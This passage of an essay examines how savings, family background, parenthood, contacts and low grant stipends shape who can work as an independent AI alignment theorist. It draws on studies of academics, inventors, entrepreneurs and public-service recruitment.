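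Such studies also tend to miss the people who struggled most. *Parenthood Penalties in Academia* (2025), for instance, uses a survey of 5,670 parents whom the researchers found through published papers, so we can learn little from it about anyone who gave up before publishing.

The amount of childcare a parent does seems to matter more than the parent's sex. In *The relationship between parenting engagement and academic performance*, a survey of 10,445 scientists with children, men who took the lead in childcare suffered productivity penalties similar to women's. Fewer than 1% of the scientists contacted gave usable answers, so this is only suggestive. But a theorist who works at home while a partner goes out to a salaried job may easily become the one who collects a sick child from nursery. *Scientist Mothers Working in Childcare Deserts Are Less Likely to Attain Tenure* (2026) also links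 a shortage of childcare around the workplace to mothers' lower chances of tenure.

A family can also make someone hold on to a secure job. In *Gender disparities in the association between marital status and intention to leave*, a study of medical researchers, 11% of married fathers intended to leave research, compared with 16% of unmarried men without children. Among women, 13% of married mothers intended to leave, compared with 8% of unmarried women without children. Neither difference was statistically significant after adjustment. If the pattern among men is real, the wish for security that keeps a father in a salaried research job could also stop him from leaving it for a grant.

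Partners' careers matter too. *Leaving Academia* covers 955 academics' partners who had wanted or held academic jobs themselves but no longer pursued them. About a third had put their partner's career, their family or both first, and the rest left for professional reasons such as a better offer. A partner with a steady salary can support a theorist between grants. But when a couple has to decide whose work determines where they live, they have less reason to choose the theorist's if the grant ends in eight months.

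A research career can also affect whether someone has children. *How parenthood contributes to gender gaps in academia* reports that women academics were less likely than men to have children, and that childless women were more likely than childless men to say career considerations had played a part. A theorist on a series of one-year grants may likewise put off having a child and stay in the field. A survey would count this person as one more childless researcher, even though the grants had led them to delay parenthood and had not changed who was doing the research.

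Cech and Blair-Loy's method could separate these possibilities. A study would follow people who were childless when they won their first grant and check whether those who later had a child left more often than those who didn't, and more often than salaried alignment researchers who became parents. Funders know whom they have paid, so they could start by asking their past grantees.

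## Do savings, family money and contacts decide who gets in?

Applicants the funder doesn't know usually have to give it something to judge, and the months they spend preparing it are unpaid. Wentworth won his first grant about a year after leaving his job, though he guessed that someone like him with a clear goal could do it in a few months.

That guess assumes a lot of earlier preparation. According to *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, he had written on LessWrong and researched problems about agency before he quit, and his undergraduate courses looked much like a doctoral programme. He advised people without this background to allow more time.

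A year without pay requires much more savings than a few months. The single theorist, who has $30,000 in savings and spends $3,000 a month, can get through three unpaid months but not twelve. The parent, who has the same savings but spends $7,500 a month, runs out of money after four.

Keeping a job and preparing in the evenings avoids this. Three months of full-time work is roughly 500 hours, which takes about a year at ten hours a week. This requires free time and energy instead of savings, and some people have little of either. A software engineer who asked LessWrong readers for advice in 2023 had a comfortable remote job but slept badly, and was too tired after work to write anything careful about alignment. The engineer had also spent a long time trying to get rich enough to do the research unpaid. One reader replied that "independently wealthy" was too vague to be useful, and that what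 mattered was how long a person could keep up a given rate of spending.

### Who pays for the unpaid months

Wentworth didn't mention what he lived on in 2019, but as a former data scientist he probably used savings. A programmer who saves $2,000 a month can cover a single person's costs for a year after 18 months, while a doctoral student who saves $200 a month would need 15 years.

A partner's salary works differently, because it doesn't run out. If the parent's partner took a job that brought home $5,000 a month, the family would need only $2,500 a month from savings, and the same $30,000 would last a year instead of four months. (Childcare would eat into that.)

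Parents can offer a free bedroom, or just a promise to help if things go wrong. The promise may be worth a lot even if the researcher never uses it. A careful person who has $30,000, spends $3,000 a month and has no family to fall back on might keep six months of spending in reserve, which leaves enough for four months of unpaid research. Someone with the same savings and spending whose parents would take them in can use all of the money and work for ten months. A survey of savings would not show this difference.

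Institutions pay some people while they prepare. Wentworth thought academics were freer than most people to focus most of their research on alignment without leaving their jobs. MATS and the other fellowships pay newcomers, and the LTFF used to give beginners grants of about six months to try alignment research. This support makes private money less important. But fellowships and funders also choose among applicants, and someone who can show six months of unpaid work probably has a better chance.

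The other approach is to spend less. *EA Hotel with free accommodation and board for two years*, the post that launched what is now CEEALAR, describes buying a 17-bedroom hotel in Blackpool, an English seaside resort, for £130,000. The founder had lost time to menial jobs that paid the bills, and wanted to spare others from having to do the same. Property in Blackpool is so cheap that a 7% annual return on the purchase price comes to about £45 per bedroom per month.

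CEEALAR now uses the hotel to house 15 to 20 residents who work on AI safety and related causes, and it doesn't ask applicants for credentials. Past residents include a mathematics graduate with an independent alignment project. CEEALAR's whole budget for 2026, including new programmes and running the building, was £270,000, or about £13,500 for each of 20 places. A typical LTFF stipend for one person was several times the amount per place.

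This is about as close as the field gets to removing the need for savings, but it is small and suits only some people. A bedroom holds at most two people, so a family couldn't live there, and anyone with a lease elsewhere would still have to pay that rent. Stays have been limited to a year. The organisation was also appealing for £30,000 to repair the roof, so it may not be a secure fallback.

### Who the funder already knows

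Wentworth's post includes a rough model of how the LTFF chose alignment researchers, which he attributed to Oliver Habryka, then one of its managers. An applicant usually needed one of three things:

1. an application that clearly showed an understanding of the alignment problem and a serious research strategy
2. a reference from someone the managers knew and trusted
3. public writing, such as LessWrong posts, that showed the same understanding.

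Wentworth expected most newcomers to rely on public writing, so the unpaid months matter a lot. An applicant who has met the right person can replace some of those months with a reference.

Getting a grant on the strength of the application alone ought to be the cheapest route, but it was rare. Wentworth thought this was partly because people wrote as they would for an academic funder. Habryka wished they would write as if they were emailing him about their plans. A friend with a grant could pass on that advice, but someone without such a friend might spend a week polishing the wrong kind of application.

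Public writing eventually brings contacts as well. Wentworth warned that this takes quite a while, especially for people outside the San Francisco Bay Area, and that experienced researchers ignore most posts that don't look promising. He suggested messaging them to ask for feedback. A newcomer could instead move to the Bay Area to meet people, but it is one of the most expensive places in the world to live, so their savings would run out faster.

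Funders don't have to be biased for contacts to matter. Suppose one applicant in five would do good work. Suppose also that 60% of the good applicants write a convincing application, and so do 20% of the others. A manager who reads a convincing application from a stranger should then put the chance of good work at

(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2) ≈ 43%.

A trusted referee might recommend 80% of the good applicants they know and only 10% of the others. If the recommendation is independent of the application, it raises the chance that the applicant is good to about 86%. A fund that wants to be at least 60% sure will pay the recommended applicant and reject the stranger, even when the two are equally able. These numbers are invented, but any funder who has to decide quickly on little evidence faces the same problem. The stranger could improve their chances by writing more in public, but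 would need money to live on while doing so.

### How contacts replace savings

Contacts also help after the first grant. A funder who has followed someone's work for a year needs less persuading to renew, and a theorist who knows several funders can ask the others if one says no. Möhn thought not having such relationships had hurt him.

Contacts can also shorten the gap between payments. A theorist whom a Manifund regrantor already trusts could perhaps get money within a month, while a stranger who just missed Lightcone Commons' first deadline could expect to wait about six. To cover the extra five months, the single theorist would need $15,000 in savings and the parent $37,500. If waits at Lightcone Commons fall to about two months, as Habryka expects, those amounts shrink to $3,000 and $7,500. Faster decisions for everyone would therefore reduce the advantage of knowing a regrantor, and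 parents would gain most.

Money and contacts can partly substitute for each other. Someone with neither has the hardest time, and people in the field would be less likely to hear about it, because that person has no friends among them and may never apply.

### Open applications and conflicts of interest

The LTFF did not require applicants to have an introduction, and neither does its successor, whereas many wealthy donors have no application form at all. But an introduction may still help an applicant, as Habryka's model implied.

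The LTFF's design also made it likely that managers would know their applicants. According to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the fund relied largely on part-time grantmakers who spent most of their time on the kind of work it wanted to fund, such as technical research or running organisations. Such people can tell a good plan from a fashionable one, but they have also worked with, argued with and possibly lived with many of the applicants.

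When the LTFF closed, Habryka's Lightcone Commons waived its 3% platform fee and 2% evaluator fee on the money it took over from the fund, to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. On $2.8 million, the two fees would have been at most $140,000.

A commenter welcomed the waiver but worried less about fees than about bias in who gets grants. In such a small field, they argued, many recipients will be friends and former colleagues of the people handing out the money. The commenter thought this was inevitable and acceptable, provided everyone recognised it. That seems right, but recognising a conflict doesn't show how much it hurts outsiders' chances. To help measure that, a funder could publish separate acceptance rates for applicants known to at least one evaluator and applicants known to none. A higher rate for acquaintances wouldn't prove favouritism, though, since stronger researchers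 tend to be better known.

### Does money get people to start?

There is much better evidence on whether money helps people work for themselves, but it comes from studies of business owners. Economists have argued for decades about how many would-be founders are held back by a lack of cash or credit.

*Liquidity Constraints, Household Wealth, and Entrepreneurship* (Hurst and Lusardi, 2004) found that the chance of becoming a business owner barely changes with wealth until about the 95th percentile, and rises only above that. Wealth also didn't matter more in industries with higher startup costs. If a lack of cash were stopping many people, the chance should have risen with wealth below the 95th percentile too, and wealth should have mattered more in those industries.

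The flat line could still hide some people who lack the money to become self-employed. Workers who have just lost a job often turn to self-employment, and many of them have little money. They would raise the entry rate among poorer households even if some other poor workers couldn't afford to leave steady jobs.

A cleaner test looks at people who became richer by luck. In *Personal Wealth and Self-Employment*, Bellon, Cookson and colleagues (2020) studied people across the United States who owned rights to natural gas under Texas. Energy companies decided when to drill, and therefore when the owners were paid. Owners who received more than $50,000 were 51% more likely to be self-employed than similar people who received little or nothing.

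Almost all of that increase came from people who already worked for themselves and kept going for longer. The money didn't prompt employees to leave their jobs, and when the payments stopped, many of the self-employed went back to regular work. Bellon and his co-authors concluded that people mostly used the money to continue work they enjoyed. The published version, *Personal Wealth, Self-Employment, and Business Ownership* (Bellon, Cookson and colleagues, 2021), reported that large windfalls did increase business formation, by 0.8 to 2.1 percentage points, but still found no effect on moves into self-employment.

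*Stock Market Wealth and Entrepreneurship* (Chodorow-Reich, Nenov and colleagues, 2026) found stronger signs of a constraint in Norway. More than half of the households that held shares directly owned only one or two companies, so luck made some richer than others with similar portfolios. A gain of about $6,000 raised the chance of founding an incorporated company by about a quarter among households with moderate wealth, but had essentially no effect among richer ones. The extra money also made the new companies more profitable, which suggests that founders had been short of capital and weren't just paying for the pleasure of being their own boss.

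The same gains in Norway reduced people's income from unincorporated self-employment. The studies disagree less than they seem to, because money affects founding a company and working for oneself differently. A theorist is much more like a freelancer than a founder, needing rent, food and a laptop, whereas a new company may need staff, premises and stock.

If theorists behave like the freelancers with Texan gas rights, savings will affect who stays in the field more than who enters it. Someone with $50,000 in savings could get through a gap between grants that would send a poorer colleague back to a software job. The comparison is weaker for the first grant, because a self-employed plumber can charge a customer in the first week, while a new theorist may earn nothing for months. I therefore expect savings to matter more at the start for a theorist than for a plumber.

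### Family background among inventors

Family money might also matter much earlier, during childhood. *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?* (Bell, Chetty and colleagues, 2017) linked patent records to tax records for 1.2 million American inventors. Among children born between 1980 and 1984, about 8 in 1,000 of those with parents in the top 1% of incomes had become inventors by their early thirties, ten times the rate among those from the poorer half of families.

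Early ability explains part of this. Using school records from New York City, Bell and his co-authors compared children from the richest fifth of families in the sample with everyone else. Among the richer children, 1.93 per 1,000 became inventors, compared with 0.52 per 1,000 of the others. If the others had matched the richer children's mathematics scores at about age eight, their rate would have been 0.96, which closes just under a third of the gap. Scores at about age thirteen account for nearly half of the gap, so the poorer children seem to fall further behind during their school years.

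Children's surroundings matter too. Nearly 1 in 1,000 inventors' children patented in the same technical class as their father, and fewer than 0.2 in 1,000 in the most closely related class. These classes are so narrow that modulators and oscillators are separate. A child could inherit a talent for engineering, but hardly a talent for modulators and not oscillators, so growing up around a particular kind of work must have an effect of its own. Girls who grew up in areas with many female inventors in a field were also more likely to patent in that field, while the number of male inventors made no difference to them.

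Bell and colleagues doubt that a lack of ready money is the main reason people from poorer families are less likely to become inventors. Children from the 99th percentile of family income were 22% more likely to become inventors than those from the 95th, and families at the 95th percentile are rarely short of cash. Among students at the same college, the gap between rich and poor was only a tenth of its overall size. If a lack of savings in adulthood were holding poorer people back, the gap between classmates should also have been large.

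That is a good argument about inventors, but most inventors can do without savings. Many work for companies, which own the patents and pay a salary from the first day. An independent theorist has no such employer, so savings could still determine which of two classmates with the same training takes up the work. The study is better evidence about who ever considers a research career than about who can afford several months of unpaid research.

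### Family background among academics

Professors are far from a cross-section of the population, even though their jobs are secure. Morgan, LaBerge and colleagues (2022), in *Socioeconomic roots of academic faculty*, surveyed 7,204 professors at American universities in eight disciplines. Of these, 22.2% had a parent with a PhD, while less than 1% of American adults had a PhD around the time the professors were born. Professors were 12 to 25 times as likely as other people to have such a parent, depending on how one compares individuals with households, and about twice as likely as other people with PhDs.

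The income difference was much smaller. The typical professor grew up in an area where household income was 23.6% above the typical figure. An area's average is a poor guide to one family's bank account, but a gap of that size seems far too small to produce a twelvefold difference. Knowing how academic careers work, or having a parent who approves of them, probably did more. Professors with a PhD parent rated their parents' support for their career at 4.5 out of 5, against 3.9 for the rest. (Only 15% of the professors contacted gave their parents' education.)

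In *Climbing the Ivory Tower* (2024), Abramitzky, Greska and colleagues traced 46,139 academics who worked in the United States between 1900 and 1969 to their childhood census records, and estimated each father's income from his occupation. About half of the academics came from the top fifth of families and under 5% from the bottom fifth. Those shares hardly changed over the seventy years, even as far more Americans went to college. Academics came from richer families than doctors or lawyers did.

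Mathematics was one of the disciplines most open to people from poorer families, and philosophy was much less open. Subjects tended to be more open the more they relied on quantitative skill relative to verbal skill. One possible reason is that a reader can check a proof without knowing who wrote it or liking how they write. Alignment theory includes both mathematical and conceptual work. If the pattern carries over, a newcomer with a theorem may need contacts less than one with a conceptual argument, whose readers have to decide whether an unfamiliar framing of the problem is worth several hours of their time.

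The father's occupation is a proxy for education, connections and much else, and Abramitzky and his co-authors don't claim that family income itself was the main cause.

### Does background still matter after a PhD?

*The Class Gap in Career Progression* (Stansbury and Rodriguez, 2026) offers a closer comparison for grant applicants. It used surveys of American PhD holders from 1993 to 2021 and in effect compared people who had taken the same kind of PhD at the same university. One group had parents without a four-year degree. The other had a parent with a graduate degree such as law or medicine, but not a PhD, which left out the advantages of an academic family.

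The two groups were equally likely to become tenured academics. But among those who did, the first group were 10% less likely to work at one of the most research-intensive universities. They also worked at institutions ranked 11% lower and earned 3% less.

Differences in research output explained at most two-fifths of the gap in rankings and less than a fifth of the gap in tenure rates. The first group also did not seem to be choosing lower-ranked places to be near family, earn more or serve a social mission.

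Stansbury and Rodriguez think contacts and unwritten know-how are more likely causes, though they couldn't test this directly. Academics from less educated families had fewer co-authors, and those co-authors had weaker publication records. These academics also won fewer grants from the National Science Foundation, a US government funder, than their own publications would predict.

That last result worries me more than the rankings do because it concerns research funding. The gap appears even though the foundation has formal procedures and asks for long applications. Nobody has compared it with a small fund that decides in a month on a short form and a reference. Such a fund might have a wider gap because it has less information about each applicant, or a narrower one, since Habryka wanted a plain explanation of the plan and didn't care about academic polish.

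### Cash, information or confidence

These studies point to money, information and confidence as things a better-off family might provide, and a lack of each would call for a different remedy. Some people know about the work and want to do it but can't pay the rent. Others have never heard of alignment theory, or don't know that funders give grants to people they don't know. Still others know about both the field and the grants but assume the grants are for other people.

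Confidence is the hardest to measure, but Wentworth's advice suggests how it could matter. He urged applicants to say what the most important problems in the field were and how they would solve them, and guessed that a large majority of people who could give clear answers would get paid. He quotes one researcher who would never have considered announcing a major contribution, and who told similar readers not to let the advice scare them off. Wentworth agreed that there were other ways in, which a reader who had grown up among professors might already have known.

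The three obstacles multiply, which makes it easy to overrate any single remedy. Imagine two groups of 1,000 equally able mathematicians, with these made-up figures:

| | Comfortable families | Poorer families |
|---|---|---|
| Know about the work and how to get paid for it | 20% | 5% |
| Of those, think they could do it | 50% | 30% |
| Of those, can afford the unpaid months | 80% | 40% |
| Number who apply | 80 | 6 |

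If funders paid everyone for the unpaid months, the number of applicants from poorer families would rise from 6 to 15, and the number from comfortable families from 80 to 100. If people from poorer families instead knew as much about the work as those from comfortable families, but got no extra money, 24 of them would apply. Bell and colleagues similarly argue that financial help for inventors reaches only people who have already come across the career.

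Money still matters. Lack of it is the only obstacle left for poorer mathematicians who already know about the work and believe they could do it, and in the example it stops 9 out of 15 of them. These people are also the easiest for a funder to find, because some of them already post on LessWrong in the evenings.

I think information and contacts have more influence on who ever tries, while cash matters more for who can finish the unpaid stage and survive a gap later. I'm more confident in the first claim because several large studies point that way. The second rests mainly on arithmetic and on what freelancers did with their gas money.

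None of these studies measures the wealth of alignment researchers, what their partners earn or how much their parents help. First-hand accounts rarely mention how much money their writers had. A funder could collect the basic facts by asking every applicant, after the decision, how many months they had worked unpaid, what they had lived on, and how long they could have continued. Without answers from rejected applicants, the funder couldn't tell whether savings are more common among successful applicants or just as common among everyone who applies.

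Even that would miss people who never applied. To reach some of them, a funder could hold a lottery among everyone who finishes an introductory alignment course and offer half of them three months of living costs to write up a research idea. If the offer made a big difference to people with little money and hardly any to those with savings, lack of money was the obstacle. If most people in both groups turned it down, the funder would have to look at what they knew about the work and whether they thought they could do it.

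## Is low pay a useful test of commitment?

A funder who pays someone to think alone for a year can't easily tell whether they are doing it, because a theorist has no manager and may have good reasons for producing nothing readable for months. Anyone can write in an application that they care about AI risk, but accepting less money than they could earn elsewhere is harder to fake. Low pay also saves the funder money. For one year, $1 million pays for ten theorists at the LTFF's typical rate of $100,000, but only seven at the corresponding industry salary of about $143,000.

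The best argument for low pay as a test of commitment is that it may keep out people who care little about the work. The argument is stronger for theory than for most jobs, because a theorist who doesn't much care can spend a long time on easy or fashionable problems before anyone notices.

A guest manager at the LTFF said the fund paid 70% of industry rates "basically to prevent grift". The forum commenter who liked that entry is difficult called commitment filters underrated, but conceded that the difficulty stops some people with families. They cited Chesterton's fence, the principle that you shouldn't remove a barrier until you know why someone put it there, and doubted that the organisers of a recruiting workshop could tell beforehand who was committed.

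Preventing grift and finding committed people are separate aims, and low pay is a poor way to prevent grift. Someone who plans to do no research would rather get $100,000 for no work than $143,000 for a full-time job, and would have time for a second job. A funder who reads their work before renewing the grant is more likely to deter them. Low pay mainly deters people who would do the research honestly but would prefer other work at the same pay, and it isn't obvious that a funder should want to turn them away.

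The discount also usually continues after a first grant, when it is less needed as a test of commitment. A would-be applicant asked the guest manager whether the fund would pay the market rate once a first grant had gone well. The manager said it sometimes did, depending partly on how good the research was, but that 70% was the norm. By then the fund could look at about six months of work, which should be better evidence of commitment than willingness to take a pay cut.

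### When low pay measures wealth

Low pay sorts applicants by two things at once: whether they want the work enough, and whether they can live on the money.

| | Can live on the grant | Cannot live on the grant |
|---|---|---|
| Committed | Accepts | Declines, and the funder loses someone it wanted |
| Not committed | Declines if a better-paid job is available | Declines |

Low pay would be a good test of commitment if everyone could live on the grant, but among people who are all committed, it only separates those who can afford to accept from those who can't. People who apply for a theory grant have often spent months reading and writing about alignment without pay, so most serious applicants are probably committed already. The more unpaid preparation a funder expects, the less it can learn about commitment from low pay, and the more it selects for wealth.

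A funder is unlikely to notice the committed people who decline because they can't live on the grant. Suppose there are 100 able applicants, 50 of them committed, and half of each group can live on the grant. If everyone who isn't committed declines, the funder ends up with 25 grantees, all committed, and doesn't see that another 25 committed people went elsewhere. That may not matter much to a funder with money for ten grants and plenty of strong applicants, but it matters a lot if the best person for the work was among those who declined.

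Low pay is also a much harder test for some people than for others. Someone will accept a grant of y over an outside option of w if y + v > w, where v is the income they would give up to do this work. Accepting the grant therefore shows only that v is greater than w − y. A laboratory researcher with a job worth $250,000 after tax would have to value the work at more than $182,000 a year to want a grant worth $68,000. A doctoral student living on $21,000 would want the same grant even if they disliked the work, as long as the extra $47,000 a year more than made up for it.

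The 70% rule reduces this problem, except for low earners, many of whom will be young. If the fund pays them their full industry rate, it isn't testing their commitment.

### Three recruitment experiments

To test whether better terms attract people who care less, economists have randomly varied how employers advertised public service jobs. None of these jobs involved research.

In 2011 Mexico's government wanted to hire 350 community development agents to work in some of the country's poorest and most violent areas. *Strengthening State Capabilities* (Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi, 2013) studied 106 recruitment sites, of which 65 advertised 5,000 pesos a month (about $500) and 41 advertised 3,750. Across these sites, 2,254 candidates took a three-hour exam that covered intelligence, personality and motivation.

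The better-paid sites attracted more able people, who had earned about 820 pesos a month more in their last jobs. They also scored 0.09 standard deviations higher on a questionnaire about motivation for public service, according to *The Role of Financial Incentives in Recruiting Public Sector Employees*, a summary by J-PAL, a network of researchers who run randomised trials on poverty. The difference is tiny, but if low pay selected for commitment, people at the better-paid sites should have scored lower. Higher pay also raised the share of candidates who accepted a job offer, from 43% to 58%.

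Dal Bó and colleagues use a model to explain how higher pay could attract more motivated people. A simplified version uses the condition above, with y now the salary and v the value someone puts on serving the public. If v and w are unrelated, a higher salary brings in people with a lower v, and average motivation falls. But suppose other employers also value motivated people, so that w = 2v. The condition then becomes y + v > 2v, or y > v. At a salary of $70,000, everyone with a v below $70,000 wants the job. Raising the salary to $100,000 adds only people whose v is between $70,000 and $100,000, who are all more motivated than anyone who wanted the job before.

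Nobody has checked whether the most committed alignment theorists also have the best job options elsewhere. If they do, using low pay to test commitment drives away the people the test is meant to identify.

The Mexican result has two weaknesses. Candidates reported their own motivation in an exam for a job they wanted, and J-PAL notes that the study didn't track how well they worked once hired.

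An experiment in Zambia, reported in *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues, 2020), provides better evidence on performance. It varied the advertised career prospects instead of pay. The government was creating a new job, community health assistant, and wanted to place two in each of 167 rural communities. None of the recruitment posters mentioned pay. In half of 48 districts, they emphasised skills and the chance of promotion to jobs such as nurse, while in the other half they emphasised serving the community.

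The researchers surveyed 1,585 applicants. Those from the career districts had better exam results. On average they seemed slightly less devoted to their communities, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24). Among the best-qualified applicants, there was almost no difference in devotion, although the estimates are imprecise. Able people have better alternatives, so an able person who applies for rural health work anyway probably cares about it.

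Selection panels hired mostly on ability, so the recruits from the career districts were more able and about equally devoted. All the recruits then trained together for a year and learned the same things about their career prospects, so later differences in performance should come from who had applied. The career recruits made 29% more household visits, and the share of young children who were underweight was 25% lower in the areas they served. In Ashraf and colleagues' model, panels that picked applicants at random might have hired more able but less devoted staff. So a funder who chooses carefully among applicants has less need to use low pay as a filter.

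The third experiment, in Uganda, supports using low pay as a filter. For *Financial Incentives as Signals*, Deserranno (2019) worked with BRAC, a large development organisation that was recruiting women to visit homes, give health advice and sell goods such as soap and salt for a small profit. Earnings varied so much that BRAC could truthfully advertise very different amounts. According to J-PAL's *Advertising Higher Earnings during Recruitment Processes for Community Service Providers in Uganda*, 4,863 women each saw one of three leaflets. One advertised earnings of up to 200,000 shillings a month (about $59), another up to 30,000, and the third at least 7,000. The leaflet a woman saw didn't affect what she would earn.

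The highest figure attracted about three applicants per vacancy, compared with two for the lowest. *Essays in Development Economics* (Deserranno, 2015), an earlier version of the study, found that women who had volunteered in health were 36% less likely to apply when they saw the highest figure, while women who had never done so were three times as likely to apply. The women BRAC hired from the high-pay group gave 55% less when asked to donate privately to a health charity.

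Recruits from the high-pay group were 14 percentage points more likely to quit within two years than those from the low-pay group. The low-pay recruits also did more pre- and postnatal checks, a central part of the job. After the study, BRAC began to emphasize volunteering more and earnings less in its recruitment.

Some of the women who quit may have been disappointed, because they had read of 200,000 shillings and earned much less. When Deserranno controlled for the recruits' social motivation, the difference in quitting shrank by 40% and was no longer statistically significant. Disappointment could explain much of the rest. A funder who actually paid a higher stipend wouldn't cause that disappointment.

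### Why the results differ

Deserranno thinks higher pay discouraged socially motivated women because it changed their idea of the job. In a separate experiment with about 6,800 women, 47% of those shown the highest pay thought health promoters worked mainly for money, compared with 40% of those shown the lowest. Higher pay shouldn't change people's view of a job's purpose if they already know the job and the employer. This doesn't fully explain the contrast with Mexico and Zambia, because the jobs there were also new, though applicants knew the governments offering them.

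The size of the difference in pay may matter too. The higher Mexican salary was a third above the lower one, while the highest Ugandan figure was almost 29 times the lowest. Deserranno also suggests that the Ugandan women were too similar in education and income for better pay to attract a noticeably more capable group.

The most important difference from grant-funded work is that the Ugandan job was part-time. Health promoters typically worked about 15 hours a week alongside another occupation, so few had to live on the pay. Low pay could therefore select for motivation without selecting much for wealth. A stipend grant usually pays for full-time work, and many grantees have nothing else to live on.

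Like research grants, these jobs attract people who want to help others, and the employer can't see everything they do. But nobody can count a theorist's insights the way a supervisor can count home visits. Also, just over half of the Zambians with the right qualifications had no paid work, so few applicants would have been giving up anything like a software engineer's salary.

Someone who has spent a year reading about alignment knows what the work involves, so a larger stipend is unlikely to change their view of it in the way the leaflets did for the Ugandan women. A mathematician who is new to the field may infer more about the work from the pay. Low pay can also put people off. One EA Forum user wrote that they took a low salary as a sign that the employer didn't value the role or their work very much.

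The Zambian experiment is probably more relevant to the length of grants than to their size. A theorist with a good chance of several years' work is in a similar position to an applicant who has been promised a career. The able people whom longer grants would attract may care just as much as those who would accept a six-month grant.

### Scientists who accept less

Researchers in other fields do give up money for work they like. In 2004 the economist Scott Stern studied postdoctoral biologists who had received several job offers. The best candidates can get both more money and more scientific freedom than everyone else, which hides the trade-off in comparisons between people, so Stern compared the offers each person had received. Among one person's offers, jobs with more opportunity to do science tended to pay less.

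The employers in Stern's study could pay less because the job was attractive in other ways, whether or not they meant to test anyone's commitment. An alignment funder may be able to pay less for the same reason. That is a good reason to expect stipends below laboratory salaries, but it doesn't mean that funders would find more committed people by cutting stipends further.

Scientists also vary a great deal in how much pay they would give up to be allowed to publish. Sauermann and Roach, in *The Price of Silence*, asked 1,400 junior life scientists what salary they would need to work at companies with different rules on publishing. Some wanted a lot more money to give up publishing, while others seemed to find publishing a burden. More able scientists wanted more on average, because they cared more about publishing.

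Sauermann and Roach point out that a scientist might take a pay cut to publish because publications lead to a better job later. In alignment, a 24-year-old might accept a $60,000 theory grant in the hope that a year of visible work will get them a $350,000 job at a laboratory. They would pass the test out of ambition, and the funder couldn't tell them apart from someone who planned to do theory for life. An older researcher has fewer years to earn the money back, so the same pay cut costs them more.

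### A charity that raised its pay

AIM, formerly Charity Entrepreneurship, trains people to start charities and was known for very low pay. Until 2026 its staff earned roughly £42,000 to £55,000 a year. AIM still thinks frugality leaves more money for people in poverty and for animals, encourages the new charities to spend carefully, and attracts staff who care about the mission.

People on the EA Forum had defended the low pay before. One pointed out that it was normal for charities outside the US and outside effective altruism. Another thought it was reasonable to set pay for people with low living costs and accept that it would rule out many others, including most Americans in cities and people with dependants. But this person wanted the charity to say so openly. This person was defending low pay as a way to stretch a budget, and didn't have to assume that those who stayed away cared less.

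In an April 2026 survey of its staff, AIM found that 47% relied on a partner, family or friends to make their finances work, and 88% were saving less than they wanted to. The percentages fit a survey of 17 people, so the 47% was probably eight people. AIM concluded that low pay was a weaker filter for commitment than it looked, because it also selects people with savings, family money or a better-paid partner. AIM had also lost its preferred candidate at least three times in 18 months over about £5,000 a year.

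AIM also argues that a salary no suitable person will accept buys nothing. If a good candidate needs £55,000 and a charity offers £50,000, it gets none of their work and has to hire someone else or leave the job undone. The same would be true of a theorist who needs $90,000 and is offered $80,000.

Under its new policy, AIM pays full-time staff in London between £40,000 and £90,000, depending on what they say they need. Staff work out a budget that AIM never sees, then ask for a single figure and give the main reasons for it. AIM doesn't negotiate or judge how they live. Almost everyone outside AIM who heard the plan predicted that staff would ask for the maximum.

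AIM's existing staff requested salaries well below the ceiling. The average salary rose by about £10,000, which would put it near £60,000 if the old average was close to the £49,000 median. This is encouraging for a funder worried about grift, but these staff had already shown that they could live on AIM's old salaries. They also had to ask people they worked with every day, and a stranger applying for a grant might feel less restraint. AIM expects future hires to use more of the range.

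### Tests that cost the applicant less

A funder could judge commitment by what applicants have already done. In Uganda, women who had volunteered in health were 13 percentage points less likely to quit, and BRAC could have asked about volunteering before it hired anyone. An alignment funder can ask about posts written in the evenings, or a study group the applicant kept going for a year. But parents have fewer free evenings, so counting hours will repeat some of the unfairness of low pay. It would be better to ask what applicants did with the time they had.

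Questionnaires are cheap, but they probably work only when little depends on the answers. The Mexican questionnaire asked candidates whether they agreed with 40 statements about public service, and they didn't know whether their answers would affect their chances. If applicants knew that a high score was worth $100,000, they would soon learn which answers to give.

A paid work sample is harder to fake. A funder could give an applicant an open problem and two weeks' pay, then read what they wrote and discuss it with them. At the full industry rate of $143,000 a year, this would cost about $5,500. The 70% rule saves about $43,000 a year per theorist, enough for almost eight such trials. The funder would also learn something about the applicant's ability, which low pay reveals only indirectly.

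That comparison favors trials slightly, because a funder that also stopped discounting its stipends would have to pay the extra $43,000 per theorist each year, on top of the cost of the trials. A funder with a fixed budget may well prefer ten theorists at a discount to seven at full pay, even if it learns nothing about their commitment.

Two weeks is also too short to show whether someone will still care about the problem in their third year. The LTFF's first grants of about six months were a longer trial, but most people with a job would have to quit to take one. Someone with children and a mortgage could more easily spread two weeks' work over two months of paid evenings and weekends, and would still have a salary if the funder said no.

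## Does a narrower pool of people mean a narrower range of ideas?

Money narrows the range of ideas in alignment theory only if three things are true. Money must affect who does the work. People's backgrounds must affect which problems they choose and which tools they use. And the field must need many approaches, so that losing some matters.

Family background clearly affects who considers research, and savings probably affect who can keep going between grants. That doesn't by itself show that the range of ideas is narrower, since a field that recruited only from wealthy families could still contain wide disagreement.

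### Do people invent for people like themselves?

Most of the evidence that background shapes research comes from products, because economists can measure who buys them. *Social Push and the Direction of Innovation* (Einiö, Feng and Jaravel, 2023) matched founders and patent holders in the United States and Finland with the people who use what they make. Women accounted for about 54% of the time people spent on the average start-up's phone app, and this share was 9 percentage points higher for all-female founding teams than for all-male ones. Among start-ups selling groceries and household goods, founders who were ten years older had customers 1.35 years older on average.

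The pattern for family income is the most relevant to the worry about alignment, and it is small. American entrepreneurs from the richest fifth of families worked in industries whose sales leaned about 4% more towards rich households than those of the industries chosen by entrepreneurs from the poorest fifth. This comparison leaves out differences between companies in the same industry, so the true gap could be larger. The American data on parents' income cover only 275 entrepreneurs, but Finnish records on about 99,000 gave almost the same figure.

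In *Who do we invent for?*, Koning, Samila and Ferguson (2021) looked for a similar pattern in more than 440,000 American medical patents from 1976 to 2010. They used software to sort the patents by whether they focused on women's health, men's health or neither. All-female teams were 35% more likely than all-male teams to focus on women's health, according to IESE (2021), the business school where Samila works. Koning wrote in *Too few women get to invent*, in The Conversation, that the difference appeared even within narrow areas such as a single type of irregular heartbeat.

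A 35% gap between teams has a smaller effect on medicine as a whole. Koning and his co-authors calculated that if women and men had been equally represented among inventors, there would have been 12% more inventions focused on women.

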